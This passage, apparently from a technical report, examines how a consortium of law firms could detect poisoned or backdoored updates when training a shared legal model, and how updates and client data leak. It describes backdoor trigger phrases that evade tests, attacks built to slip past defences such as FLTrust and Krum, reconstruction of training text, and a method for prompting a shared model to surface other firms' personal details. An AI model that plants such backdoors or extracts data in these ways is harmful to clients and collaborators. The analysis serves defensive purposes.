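| Share of trusted examples from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits, attack designed against FLTrust | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
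| Photographs, attack designed against FLTrust | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so a 10% share is balanced, and a 90% error rate is no better than guessing. The consortium could label a hundred trusted clauses cheaply, but if the model distinguishes 25 clause types, that is only four of each, and possibly none from a shipping contract. A specialist whose work is missing from the trusted clauses will probably get a low trust score in every round.

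### Letting the firms vote on the new model

The firms' own files are a much larger test set, and they needn't leave the firms. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the coordinator combines the updates first and then sends the resulting model to a group of participants. Each participant compares it with a series of previously accepted models. For every class, the participant calculates how often the new model misses that class, how often it wrongly chooses it, and how much both rates have changed since the previous model. If the change is out of line with earlier changes, the participant votes to reject the model. The coordinator discards the round if enough participants vote to reject.

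In a test on photographs, a single attacker made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. Ten of the 100 participants voted in each round, and none of the voters held such pictures. With a history of about 20 models and five votes needed for rejection, the participants caught every attack and rejected 2–3% of clean rounds. When the coordinator alone tested the models on its own data, it also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of clean rounds.

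The number of earlier models in the history affects how many attacks the method misses. It missed every attack on a set of handwritten characters when the history held about ten models, and participants missed 60% of the attacks on photographs in one setting when it held about 30.

A consortium that trains for 20 rounds would finish before it had 20 accepted models to compare. Andreina and colleagues started voting only after 10,000 rounds in one set of tests and after about 530 in another. The method might suit a consortium that keeps updating its model for years, but the attack in these tests changed the model abruptly in one round, so the results don't show whether voters would notice a bias that grows slowly.

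A dishonest firm can also vote falsely, and honest firms can misjudge. If one of the seven firms lies and *w* honest firms are wrong, a clean model may receive 1 + *w* votes against it, while a poisoned one may receive only 6 − *w*. The rejection threshold must therefore be more than 1 + *w* votes and no more than 6 − *w*. If two honest firms are wrong, only a threshold of four votes meets both conditions, and if three are wrong, no threshold does.

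Giving each firm one vote is a serious problem for rare practice areas. If an attack affects only shipping clauses, the shipping specialist may be the only firm able to notice, and the others can outvote it. An objection backed by examples should therefore lead to an investigation even if the other six firms see nothing wrong.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the detection method and kept the model's error rates normal on its own data. The participants' votes caught at least eight-ninths of these attacks in every setting, while the coordinator alone missed a third of them in two of the three settings. Judging by the fractions, each setting probably had only about nine attacks, so the rates are rough. The difference is still plausible, because the attacker couldn't tune its model to files it had never seen.

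### Testing blends instead of single updates

A vote on the combined model can't show which firm's update caused a problem. Testing each update separately could, but if rivals run the tests, they receive one another's updates and may be able to reconstruct text from them.

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) sends out blended models to avoid this. For a small federation, it recommends making one blend for each participant, with a quarter from that participant's update and three-quarters from other updates that point in a similar direction. For a large one, it groups similar updates and averages each group. Participants acting as validators measure how much each blend reduces the loss on each class compared with the previous shared model. The coordinator discards reports that look abnormal, averages the rest, and ranks the blends by their worst result on any class. It then clips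 and averages the updates behind the better half.

Kabir and colleagues tested this with 40% of participants maliciously relabelling one class as another. The table shows the share of the targeted class that the final model still recognised.

| | Photographs | Loan records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.7% | 47.6% |
| FLAME | 48.9% | 82.2% |
| FLTrust | 57.2% | 89.1% |
| FLShield, grouped updates | 81.1% | 97.4% |
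| FLShield, one blend per participant | 83.6% | 97.7% |
| Average of honest updates only | 83.6% | 95.9% |

The loan records are divided by US state, as in the CONTRA tests. FLTrust did worse on photographs here than in its own paper, but this attack targeted a single class and had twice the share of attackers.

Validators needed to measure loss, which reflects how confident the model is and so can reveal an update's effect before any answer changes. When they reported changes in accuracy instead, the coordinator accepted 26% of the malicious blends, and the model recognised only 25% of the targeted class. When validators lied, the model recognised 83% of that class if the coordinator discarded abnormal reports, but only 16% if it didn't.

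Several features would cause problems in a group of seven. The coordinator discards about half the updates in every round, even when everyone is honest. Ranking by the worst class could penalise the shipping specialist if its update makes the model slightly worse at employment clauses. Firms without shipping clauses would leave that part of their reports blank, and the coordinator would estimate the missing figures from the other reports, so the specialist could end up largely rating its own update.

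The privacy of the blends is also uncertain at this size. Kabir and colleagues couldn't reconstruct recognisable photographs from them, but they tested groups of 25 and 50. The method works only for classifiers, and they expect it to be hard to extend to text generation. A consortium that wanted its model to draft clauses would need a different method.

### Testing on files that nobody else can read

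*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests individual updates on private data without showing the updates or the data to other participants. Each participant splits its update and a few of its training examples into pieces that look random, then sends them to several computers. The computers calculate jointly with these pieces and reveal only the new shared model.

If the federation expects *m* dishonest participants, the computers pick 2*m* + 1 participants to supply the test data for each update. They calculate how much the update changes the model's accuracy on each chosen participant's examples, drop the highest and lowest *m*/2 results, and average the rest to get the update's score. They then discard the *m* updates with the lowest scores, along with any that are too long.

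Under ordinary attacks, SLVR performed about as well as four simpler checks. But when attackers knew which defence they faced, the model trained with SLVR reached 73% accuracy on photographs, compared with 29% for the best of the other checks. Ten of the 100 participants were malicious, and Choi and colleagues let them report the most damaging scores possible from their own test data, −1 for honest updates and +1 for malicious ones.

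That protection may not carry over to a small consortium. With ten liars among 100 participants, a committee of 21 contains about two on average, and the rule drops five scores from each end. If the seven firms plan for two liars, each committee has five members and the rule drops only one score from each end. Suppose both liars are on the committee and give an honest update −1, while the other three members find that it improves accuracy by 2, 3 and 3 points and give it 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. Trimming removes only one −1, and the remaining three scores average −0.32. The median of all five scores is 0.02, so the consortium should use the median instead.

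Private test data has the advantage of staying current. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues started with participants who held handwritten digits and later added others with photographs of house numbers. Checks that used a fixed set of handwritten digits to judge an update's length rejected every update from the newcomers, while SLVR's accuracy tests adapted. Checks based on fixed legal test data could likewise reject updates from a newly hired shipping team.

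Accuracy tests are slow but feasible for a small model. With ten participants, ten test examples each and an image model of about 11 million parameters, they took 35 minutes per round over a simulated long-distance connection. Twenty rounds would take less than 12 hours. Accuracy on ten examples can only change in steps of ten percentage points. A version that measures the model's confidence instead gives finer results and took about half as long. An 8-billion-parameter language model would need far more computation to test.

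Pieces of client files would also leave the firm. They would be unreadable, but the firm would still have to decide whether its duties to clients permit this.

### Who should hold a legal test

A consortium has three realistic sources of test clauses: published documents, a sealed collection held by a neutral body, and the firms' own files.

| | Public contracts and judgments | Sealed set with a neutral body | Tests inside each firm |
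|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the test | None | Good, if the body reports little | Good |
| Rare practice areas | Only what gets published | The body can commission clauses | Strong at specialist firms, weak elsewhere |
| Disputed labels | Often one answer per clause | A panel can record several answers | Each firm applies its own view |
| False results | Anyone can repeat the test | The firms must trust the body | A firm can lie about its result |

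Public documents are cheap to obtain and raise the fewest confidentiality problems. But any firm can train on them, and an existing language model may already have been trained on them. A saboteur can also check that its update does well on the test before sending it. Court judgments also tend to quote disputed clauses, which aren't typical of contracts in general.

A university, a professional body or a retired judge with technical help could hold a sealed test set. The holder would have to limit what it reports. If it publishes exact scores on 2,000 clauses, a firm that changes the model's answer to one clause can tell whether the new answer is right from a change of 0.05 percentage points in the score. Reporting only a pass or a fail leaks much less, and the holder can also replace some of the clauses each year.

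If the firms supply the neutral body's test clauses, each firm will know part of the test, and a malicious firm could submit clauses with false labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if an insider poisons the trusted data. Independent lawyers, or lawyers from a firm other than the one that supplied the clause, should therefore label each one. Using client documents would require the clients' consent or careful redaction, so lawyers might have to write some clauses for the test.

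Rare practice areas need more than their natural share of the test clauses. If 40 of the 2,000 clauses concern shipping and the model labels 80% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. With 400 shipping clauses, it is about 4 points. The neutral body should report results for each practice area separately, because the model could fail on shipping and still score well overall if much of the test concerns finance.

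Disagreement between lawyers can make a harmless update look bad. Suppose experienced lawyers disagree about 200 of the 2,000 labels, and an update moves the model from one defensible answer to another on 60 of them. If only the original answers count as correct, measured accuracy falls by three percentage points. The holder could accept either answer or leave disputed clauses out of the decision. It should also include the governing law with every clause.

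Tests that firms run on their own files cover the work that matters most to them, but the results are hard to verify. A firm could hide a good result to block a rival's contribution. An honest firm could also mislead the others if its files are mislabelled. For example, a correct model will appear to make mistakes at a firm that has filed its indemnities under warranties for years. Trusted hardware could confirm that a firm ran the approved test, but not that its labels were right.

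The best arrangement is probably to accept or reject a model based on the sealed set, and to let firms raise objections based on their own tests. A firm that objects would give the neutral body a few redacted clauses that the model got wrong. Public documents could be used for practice and debugging.

### Backdoors that the test never triggers

As the change-of-control example showed, a backdoor may not lower the test score if the test lacks the trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in one change-of-control clause in 10,000, even a test with 2,000 such clauses has an 82% chance of not containing it. Andreina and colleagues point out that defenders can't measure how well a backdoor works when only the attacker knows which inputs activate it.

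The voters in their experiments caught backdoors anyway because planting one also changed the error rates on ordinary images. FLShield relies on a similar side effect. In its tests, a backdoor went unnoticed when very few of the 64 examples in each training batch were poisoned, but it was also ineffective when fewer than eight were. A text backdoor might have a smaller side effect. One backdoor attack on the loan records weakened the version of FLShield recommended for small federations.

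Testing each clause type separately helps detect broad damage. If change-of-control clauses make up 3% of the test and the model gets half of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on that type falls by 50 points. A backdoor is harder to detect because it affects fewer clauses. In the earlier example, three of 300 change-of-control clauses contained the trigger phrase, so accuracy on that type would fall by one point.

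To search directly for a trigger phrase, the consortium could take 200 change-of-control clauses that the model rates as high risk, insert a candidate phrase into each, and count how many ratings drop to low. It would then repeat this with other phrases and compare the results with an earlier model's. If one odd phrase changes 190 ratings in the new model and none in the old one, a lawyer should look at that phrase.

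Nobody can test every phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences. A list of 100,000 phrases from real contracts would be manageable. Testing each on 200 clauses would take 20 million classifications, or under six hours at 1,000 per second. The search will also find innocent phrases, such as "only with the customer's prior consent", which may well lower the risk of a clause and which a good model should react to. An attacker could still evade the search by choosing a phrase that isn't on the list or a trigger that needs two phrases together.

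Each firm can also look for changes without labelled data, by running the old and new models over its own contracts and reading the clauses whose rating has dropped from high to low. This would find a trigger that already occurs in the firm's files, but not one that the attacker plans to write into a future contract.

### What three firms contribute

The consortium may also want to know how much each firm has contributed, perhaps to set its fee. Suppose firms A, B and C can train in any combination, and the table shows how many points of accuracy each combination gains over a baseline model.

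| Firms taking part | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 20 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 30 | 32 |

A and B have nearly duplicate data, so together they gain only two points more than either does alone. C has different data and adds ten points to any combination.

Leave-one-out valuation compares the full result with the result when one firm is missing. Without A, the gain falls from 32 to 30 points, so A is worth 2. B is also worth 2, and C is worth 10. These values add up to only 14 of the 32 points because removing either A or B has little effect while the other is present, but removing both would reduce the gain by 22 points.

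The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a firm's average contribution over every order in which the firms could join:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The values add up to 32, and A and B share the credit for what they have in common. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the gain from a group *S* and *n* is the number of firms, firm *i*'s value is

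$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Leave-one-out measures how much the others would lose if a firm left, which is useful when a firm threatens to leave. The Shapley value is a better basis for dividing a reward, though the data don't show that this division is the fair one.

### When the scores decide votes or fees

Calculating exact Shapley values means training a model for every possible group of firms, which is seven models for three firms and 127 for seven. Leave-one-out needs only eight models for seven firms. The coordinator could avoid training the 127 models by keeping each round's updates and averaging them in all 127 combinations, which takes 2,540 tests over 20 rounds. But this only measures the value of each update to the model that all seven firms had built so far, and the coordinator has to see every update separately.

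A small difference in accuracy may be noise. Suppose the models trained with and without firm A differ by two points of accuracy, and only one of them is right on 10% of the test clauses. On 500 clauses, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, so A's contribution could be zero. On 2,000 clauses, it is 1.4 points. Training the same model again with a different random start adds further variation. Changing a firm's voting power or a large fee because of such a small difference would be unwise.

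Rewards also give firms new reasons to cheat. Suppose A registers an affiliate with a copy of its data. The affiliate adds nothing to the model, but the Shapley values become 7 for A, 7 for the affiliate, 8 for B and 10 for C. A's group gets 14 points of credit instead of 11, and B loses 3. Under leave-one-out, A and its affiliate would each get zero credit. Counting firms under common control as one participant prevents this trick under either method.

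A also gains if B leaves. A's Shapley value rises from 11 to 20, and its leave-one-out value from 2 to 20, although the shared model gets worse. A firm with a close competitor in the consortium would therefore have reason to vote against that competitor's updates or to accuse it of poisoning.

Whoever chooses the test also influences the payments. If the test has no shipping clauses, a shipping specialist like C could score zero. A firm that plants a backdoor can still earn full credit for the honest part of its update, because the test doesn't detect the backdoor. Equal votes and modest fees are therefore safer than basing votes and fees on the scores. The payments discussed earlier for deterring dishonesty don't solve this problem if they rely on the same flawed scores.

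A firm that has to pay more because of a low score will want to check it. An independent auditor could do so by repeating the calculation from the same updates, test version and training settings. Someone would therefore have to keep all seven firms' individual updates, which may reveal something about their clients' files. Trusted hardware could confirm that the approved scoring program ran, but the auditor would still have to examine whether the test was fair.

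## Checking updates that must stay secret

Most of the checks described so far require the coordinator to examine each firm's update separately. The firms have good reason to refuse, because anyone who sees an update may be able to recover part of the client files used to compute it. Cryptography can hide the updates from the coordinator, but the coordinator then can't use these checks to find a saboteur's update.

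Both experiments on leaks below used legal text, and one also used medical records and CVs. Researchers tested the defences on images and other general data, so applying those results to law firms is an inference.

### Rebuilding text from an update

A curious coordinator can start with random text, calculate the update it would produce, and compare that with the update a firm sent. It then adjusts the text to bring the two updates closer and repeats this thousands of times. Once the updates nearly match, the text should resemble what the firm trained on.

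Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Data Reconstruction Attacks on Real-world Dataset for Federated Natural Language Understanding*, tested three attacks of this kind, which date from 2019 to 2022. They collected 1,150 Chinese court documents, medical consultations and CVs, replaced the personal details with invented ones in the same format, and used ChatGPT to translate everything into English. Each of three participants held one type of document. The participants trained a small language model and sent the coordinator an update after every batch of 1, 8 or 32 texts. The coordinator followed the training rules but tried to read the documents.

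| Texts in each batch | 1 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recovered somewhere in the batch, Chinese | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Words recovered somewhere in the batch, English | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Personal details recovered by the best attack, Chinese | 6.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Personal details recovered by the best attack, English | 14.8% | 7.2% | 5.0% |

The attacks recovered nearly all the words but put them in the wrong order and mixed together text from different documents. For a record of one patient's height, weight and fever, the output contained the word "fever" among fragments of other patients' records. Larger batches contained more documents to mix up, so the attacks recovered fewer names and addresses intact.

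The legal documents leaked the most. In English, with batches of eight, the attacks recovered 12–13% of the personal details in legal texts, 4–6% of those in CVs and about 2% of those in medical texts.

The highest recovery of personal details with batches of 32 is 5.0%, according to the tables in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The paper's text mistakenly gives 8.62%, which is the tables' figure for a different measure. The attacks also recovered about twice as many personal details in English as in Chinese, so the paper's claim that Chinese text is easier to recover is true of words but not of personal details.

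Even a jumble of words could harm a law firm's client if it included the names of two listed companies and the word "merger". But an update from one of the seven firms would combine the effects of 5,000 clauses, which should be harder to untangle than 32 short texts. Newer attacks may do better than these three.

Training only an adapter makes it harder to rebuild the training text from a participant's updates. A score for how closely the rebuilt text matched the original fell from 11.3 when participants trained the whole model to 1.1 when they trained LoRA adapters. This is partly because LoRA leaves the model's word embeddings frozen. Freezing only the embeddings lowered the score to 4.8.

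### Asking the shared model for names

A participant can also look for other firms' client details in the shared model, which every participant receives. Hiding the updates does nothing to prevent this. *Simple Yet Effective* describes such an attack on language models that five simulated participants fine-tuned with adapters for ten rounds on Chinese legal documents. The attacker follows all the training rules, then takes these steps on its own computers:

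1. It finds the personal details in its own files and copies the passage of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that comes before each one.
2. It gives each passage to the shared model and lets the model continue the text 15 times.
3. It collects the continuations, some of which may begin with a name, address or birthday from another participant's files.

The researchers counted how many of 8,870 details that only one other participant held turned up in this way. Using 71,006 passages, the attack found between 20% and 31% of the details, depending on the language model. The highest share it found was 56.6%, using about 3 million passages and 45 million continuations, or roughly 9,000 continuations for each detail found. For that result, the attacker had also trained its copy of the model to produce personal details.

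These percentages overstate what an attacker would learn. The researchers could recognise a match because they had the victim's files, but a real attacker would have 45 million continuations and no files to check them against. Some matches may also be chance, since a model that produces millions of dates will produce many real birthdays.

Much of the information also came from the original language models. The researchers ran the attack with the 71,006 passages on two models before and after federated training:

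| Details matched | Qwen1 | Baichuan2 |
|---|---|---|
| By both the original and the trained model | 1,801 | 2,161 |
| Only by the trained model | 682 | 407 |
| Only by the original model | 518 | 405 |

Baichuan2 matched 2,566 details before it was trained on any participant's data and 2,568 afterwards. The researchers treat the 407 that only the trained model produced as evidence of memorisation. But the original model produced almost as many that the trained model did not, so random variation could account for most of the 407. The evidence is a little stronger for Qwen1, which matched 164 more details after training than before.

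Replacing the personal details in the training data with asterisks lowered Qwen1's rate only from 22.9% to 22.7%. The researchers suggest the original models had already seen these public court documents, and that their own labels missed some details. They also attacked two models whose developers hadn't trained them on Chinese legal documents, and matched 23% and 26% after one round. Those results cover the models only after training, so they don't show how many matches were guesses.

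An original model wouldn't know the contents of a law firm's private files, so the consortium's figure could be well above or below 56.6%. Exposing even a few real names would still be serious. The risk applies mainly to a model that drafts or summarises. The clause classifier returns only a label, so nobody can ask it to finish a sentence.

### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator see the sum of the updates but no single update. In the best-known version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

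Suppose three firms have updates of 2, 5 and 3:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +4 | −4 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | −1 | | +1 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Number sent | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The coordinator receives 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 10, the same total as the true updates. In practice the firms choose masks from such a wide range that the numbers they send look random.

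If firm C's connection fails before it sends anything, its masks don't cancel. The coordinator has 5 from A and 4 from B, which add up to 9 instead of the true total of 7. A and B must reveal the masks they shared with C, −1 and +3, so that the coordinator can subtract the extra 2. But if C's message arrives late, the coordinator could use those masks to uncover C's update. Google's original protocol prevents this by adding another mask that only C knows.

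Secure aggregation doesn't protect a firm's update if enough of its rivals collude. Every firm can work out the sum of the updates from the change in the shared model. If three firms' updates add up to 10, and A and B tell each other that theirs were 2 and 5, they can work out that C's was 3. In a group of seven, two colluding firms learn only the sum of the other five updates, and it takes six to isolate one firm's update.

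In *DSFL*, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) criticise secure aggregation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants. This is a problem for a thousand phones, which form 499,500 pairs, but seven firms form only 21.

The bigger drawback is that the coordinator can no longer check individual updates. Suppose B multiplies its update by seven and sends 35, masked as 34. The sum is then 40, and the coordinator may notice that this is unusually large, but it can't tell who caused it. It also can't clip updates, take their median, apply Krum or make comparisons with trusted examples, because these methods need the separate updates.

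The coordinator can still test the combined model on a sealed set of clauses or by having the firms vote. If the model fails, the coordinator has to discard the whole round, including six honest updates. A saboteur could make every round fail and stop the training without anybody learning which firm was responsible.

### Proving that an update is small

One way to restore a check is to make each firm prove something about its hidden update, as RoFL (2023) and EIFFeL (2022) do.

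In RoFL, a firm first sends a commitment, a code that ties it to particular numbers without revealing them. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the coordinator that the update's size is within a limit and reveals nothing else about the hidden numbers. The coordinator can also check that the masked update contains the committed numbers, so a firm can't send a different update from the one covered by its proof.

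In EIFFeL, the firms split their updates into random-looking pieces, distribute the pieces among themselves, and together check each update against a rule, which need not be about size. The updates stay private unless enough firms collude to reassemble them. RoFL doesn't require firms to hold pieces of one another's updates, but the firms rely on the coordinator to reject any update whose proof fails.

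With a limit of 6, the updates 2, 5 and 3 all pass, and a firm that sends 35 can't produce a valid proof. But a firm that sends −5 instead of 5 also passes, which makes the sum 0 instead of 10, so the model doesn't change in that round. A size proof doesn't show that an update's content is honest, so a backdoor built up slowly from updates of normal size would pass every time.

The limit is also harder to choose when updates are secret, because the firms must agree on it in advance or use more cryptography to calculate the median length in each round. An honest firm whose update exceeds the limit would have to shrink it before sending.

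Proofs take computing time, which grows with the number of parameters. Herath and colleagues describe this overhead as substantial in a related system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. A proof for an adapter would take far less computing time than one for the whole language model. SLVR, described earlier, can also apply a size limit to hidden updates.

### Splitting updates between two servers

A firm can split its update into two random-looking pieces instead of masking it, and send each piece to a different server. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and the two combine only their totals. Neither server can read an update alone, but they could read every update if they shared the pieces.

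ELSA (2023) uses this arrangement. According to Herath and colleagues, its participants supply range proofs, which show that their numbers lie within set limits, and the two servers check each other's work. As with RoFL, a harmful update within the limits would pass.

LSFL, another design from 2023, lets the servers compare updates with the average without proofs. A firm with an update of 5 might choose −4 as its noise, and send 5 − 4 = 1 to the first server and 5 + 4 = 9 to the second. To help find outliers, the second server calculates the average update and sends the first server the difference between that average and half of the piece it received from each firm.

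Herath and colleagues explain how one dishonest firm can break this. Suppose firm A's second piece is −8 and firm B's is 9. The average update is 3.33, so the first server receives −4 − 3.33 = −7.33 for A and 4.5 − 3.33 = 1.17 for B. When the server subtracts A's number from B's, the average cancels out, leaving 8.5, half the gap between the two pieces. If A tells the first server that its piece was −8, the server can calculate that B's was −8 + 17 = 9. It already has B's other piece, 1, so it can calculate B's update as (1 + 9)/2 = 5. It can do the same for every other firm.

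DSFL, their replacement, compares groups of participants:

1. One server assigns the participants to overlapping groups. With ten participants, there are six groups of three and a seventh that contains everybody.
2. The servers calculate each group's average update and its distance from the overall average.
3. Each participant's score is the sum of the distances of all the groups it belongs to.
4. The servers leave out the participants whose scores are furthest from the median score.
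5. A participant loses credit each time the servers leave it out, and has to leave the federation when its credit runs out.

With ten clients, Herath and colleagues measured these costs per round:

| | Time | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22.4 ms | 512 KB |
| DSFL | 55.9 ms | 1,088 KB |
| LSFL | 58.1 ms | 1,100 KB |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1,020.3 ms | 13.2 MB |

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Any of the four options would be fast enough for seven law firms at this scale, so the firms should choose based on security.

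In the DSFL abstract, Herath and colleagues claim to have removed the assumption that the two servers don't collude, but their security theorems depend on it. DSFL's small groups are also a risk because the server that combines the pieces sees each group's average. If two members of a group of three tell that server their updates, it can calculate the third member's.

The scores are also a doubtful way to find a saboteur. Each participant's score adds up the distances of its groups, so it depends partly on how many groups the server assigned it to. A shipping specialist would raise the distance of every group it joined, and the credit system might then expel it without investigation.

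The accuracy results come from image datasets, and some are hard to explain. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, DSFL reached 68.0% with 30% of participants malicious, while plain averaging reached 55.2% with no malicious participants. A defence under attack shouldn't outperform honest training by that much, so the two methods may not have been tested under comparable conditions. On the uneven version of the same dataset, plain averaging scored 9.4% with 10% malicious participants in one table but 28.1% with 20% in another.

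In any two-server design, the consortium must find two organisations that won't collude. Two member firms would be a poor choice, because together they could read their competitors' updates. A university and a commercial data centre with no common owner would be better.

### A published defence that leaked

ShieldFL (2022) was designed to use two servers and encryption to detect poisoned updates without revealing any update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can expose far too much information to one of the servers.

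ShieldFL compares each encrypted update with the previous round's combined update. Before the second server decrypts them, the first server adds random noise to both. It has to add the same noise to each, because otherwise it couldn't remove the effect of the noise from the result. Suppose the previous combined update was 4:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 2 | 5 | 3 |
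| Noise | 30 | 11 | 52 |
| Update plus noise | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| Previous combined update plus noise | 34 | 15 | 56 |
| Difference | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The second server doesn't have the true updates or the noise, but it has the third and fourth rows and can subtract one from the other to get the exact differences between the firms' updates. If A reveals that its update was 2, the server can calculate that B's was 5 and C's was 3. Every participant also receives the combined update of 4, so any of them could give the server that number instead.

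In the repaired version, the first server multiplies the encrypted numbers before it adds noise. Suppose an update is (1, 2) and the reference is (3, 1). The products are 3 and 2, and the first server adds noise of 10 and −4 to get 13 and −2. The second server decrypts these and adds them to get 11. The first server subtracts the total noise, 6, and gets 5, the correct result for the comparison. The second server never sees an update, even with noise added. The repair also needs two exchanges between the servers for each comparison, while ShieldFL needs four.

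The repair still requires a lot of trust. A key centre creates the secret key and splits it among the servers and participants. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may not have a key centre they all trust, and suggest that several parties could generate the key together. They also say that if one server breaks the rules, the updates stay private but the combined result may be wrong.

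The privacy claim looks too strong. The key centre splits the same secret key separately for each participant, giving one part to the first server and the other to the participant. As described, the first server and any one participant could combine their parts to recover the key and decrypt everyone's updates. The security proof covers two servers that follow the rules and don't collude with each other, but not a server that colludes with a participant.

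The poisoning check would probably also penalise a specialist. In each round, the scheme takes the update least similar to the previous combined update as its example of poison, even if nobody is attacking, and gives less weight to updates that resemble it. If the shipping specialist's update is the example and the other six firms' updates each have a similarity of 0.2 to it, the specialist's confidence score is 45% of each other firm's. The scheme multiplies this score by a credit score that gradually moves towards it, so the specialist's weight falls towards 20% of another firm's, or about 3% of the total. The paper suggests leaving out firms whose weight is below 5%.

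Wu and colleagues cite work that found leaks in two schemes other than ShieldFL, namely LSFL and the earlier two-server defence PEFL. All three leaked while comparing updates with a shared reference. A consortium should therefore ask independent cryptographers to examine any such scheme rather than rely on a published proof alone.

### Protected hardware at the coordinator

The coordinator can also run its program in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a computer described earlier. Before sending anything, each firm checks the hardware's signed statement that the approved program is running. It then encrypts its updates so that only that program can read them.

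The program can read every update, so it can use any of the earlier checks, including clipping to the median length and comparisons with trusted clauses. It would calculate with ordinary numbers, which should be much faster than using encrypted ones. Herath and colleagues object that such systems depend on particular hardware and may be hard to scale, though scale is hardly a concern with seven firms.

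As on participants' computers, the hardware proves only which program ran. The firms have to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the code. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware, sometimes by physically tampering with the machine, so a competitor shouldn't host the hardware.

The program should also limit its output, releasing only the combined model and sending any alarm to the neutral person who investigates it. If the program publishes each firm's similarity to the others every week, members may notice when a rival takes on a new kind of work. With Krum, even the combined model would reveal one firm's update.

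For a small consortium, this is probably the most practical way to keep the earlier checks. Firms that don't trust the hardware could use secure aggregation with size proofs and test only the combined model, but they would be unlikely to trace a slow attack.

### Noise that hides clients and saboteurs

Differential privacy adds noise to updates, which protects each training example even in the finished model. Unlike encryption during training, it therefore protects against a participant that searches the shared model for names.

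In local differential privacy, each firm adds the noise before it sends its update. If *x* and *x*′ are two datasets that differ in one example, the noisy result *M* must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

for every possible output *y*. With ε = 0.1, one clause can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is not much of a promise. The guarantee covers one example, so it is much weaker for a client whose name appears in 400 clauses.

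The same formula limits the influence of poisoned data. If a firm adds the noise correctly, at ε = 0.1 one mislabelled clause can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, and three can change it by at most 1.35. But for the 300 clauses in the change-of-control example, the limit is *e*³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is too large to offer any useful protection. A dishonest firm that edits its update can also leave out the noise.

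Noise also makes a bad update harder to recognise. Suppose six honest firms would change a parameter by between 0.9 and 1.2, and a saboteur sends −2. Without noise, the saboteur is obvious. If every honest firm adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, some may well send values below −2.

That much noise would also harm the model, because seven firms are too few for it to average out. Averaging seven such updates leaves noise of 1.13, which is larger than the change the firms want to make. With a million phones, it would be 0.003. In their tests of reconstruction attacks, Zhang and colleagues chose a noise level that left the model with about 80% of its normal performance, and adapters still gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy.

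In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed attacks on three training methods that add noise to protect privacy. One method, LDP-FL, shows how privacy can help an attacker. A participant may send only one of two values for each parameter. If parameters range from −1 to 1 and ε = 1, the two values are +2.16 and −2.16. An honest firm whose parameter is 0.2 sends +2.16 with a probability of 55% and −2.16 otherwise, so the values it sends average 0.2 over many attempts.

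An attacker ignores the probabilities and always sends whichever value suits it. A single −2.16 doesn't reveal an attack, because honest firms often send it too. But a firm that always sends −2.16 pulls the average more than twice as far as any honest parameter could. With stronger privacy, at ε = 0.1, the two values are about +20 and −20, so the attacker's influence is roughly nine times as great.

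Wang and colleagues also adapted their attacks to get past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and report that the adapted attacks still seriously damaged the shared model. Some versions require the attacker to intercept the other participants' noisy updates, which a law firm normally couldn't do. Others need only the attacker's own data and, in some cases, the number of honest participants, both of which a consortium member would have.

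Wang and colleagues point out that sabotage is especially harmful when participants have a privacy budget, a limit on how much all their noisy updates together may reveal. If a saboteur ruins a training run after the firms have used up their budgets, the firms can't train again without revealing more about the same clients than the budgets allow.

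## Contracts, records and remedies between rivals

If one of the seven firms ruins a training run, the others will want to know who did it, what they can do about it, and which clients to tell. The answers depend on what the firms agreed and recorded before the first round. No group of law firms seems to have published such an agreement. The closest guide is the experience of drug companies that have run federations with their competitors, though applying it to law firms is an inference.

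### Five drug companies and one protein model

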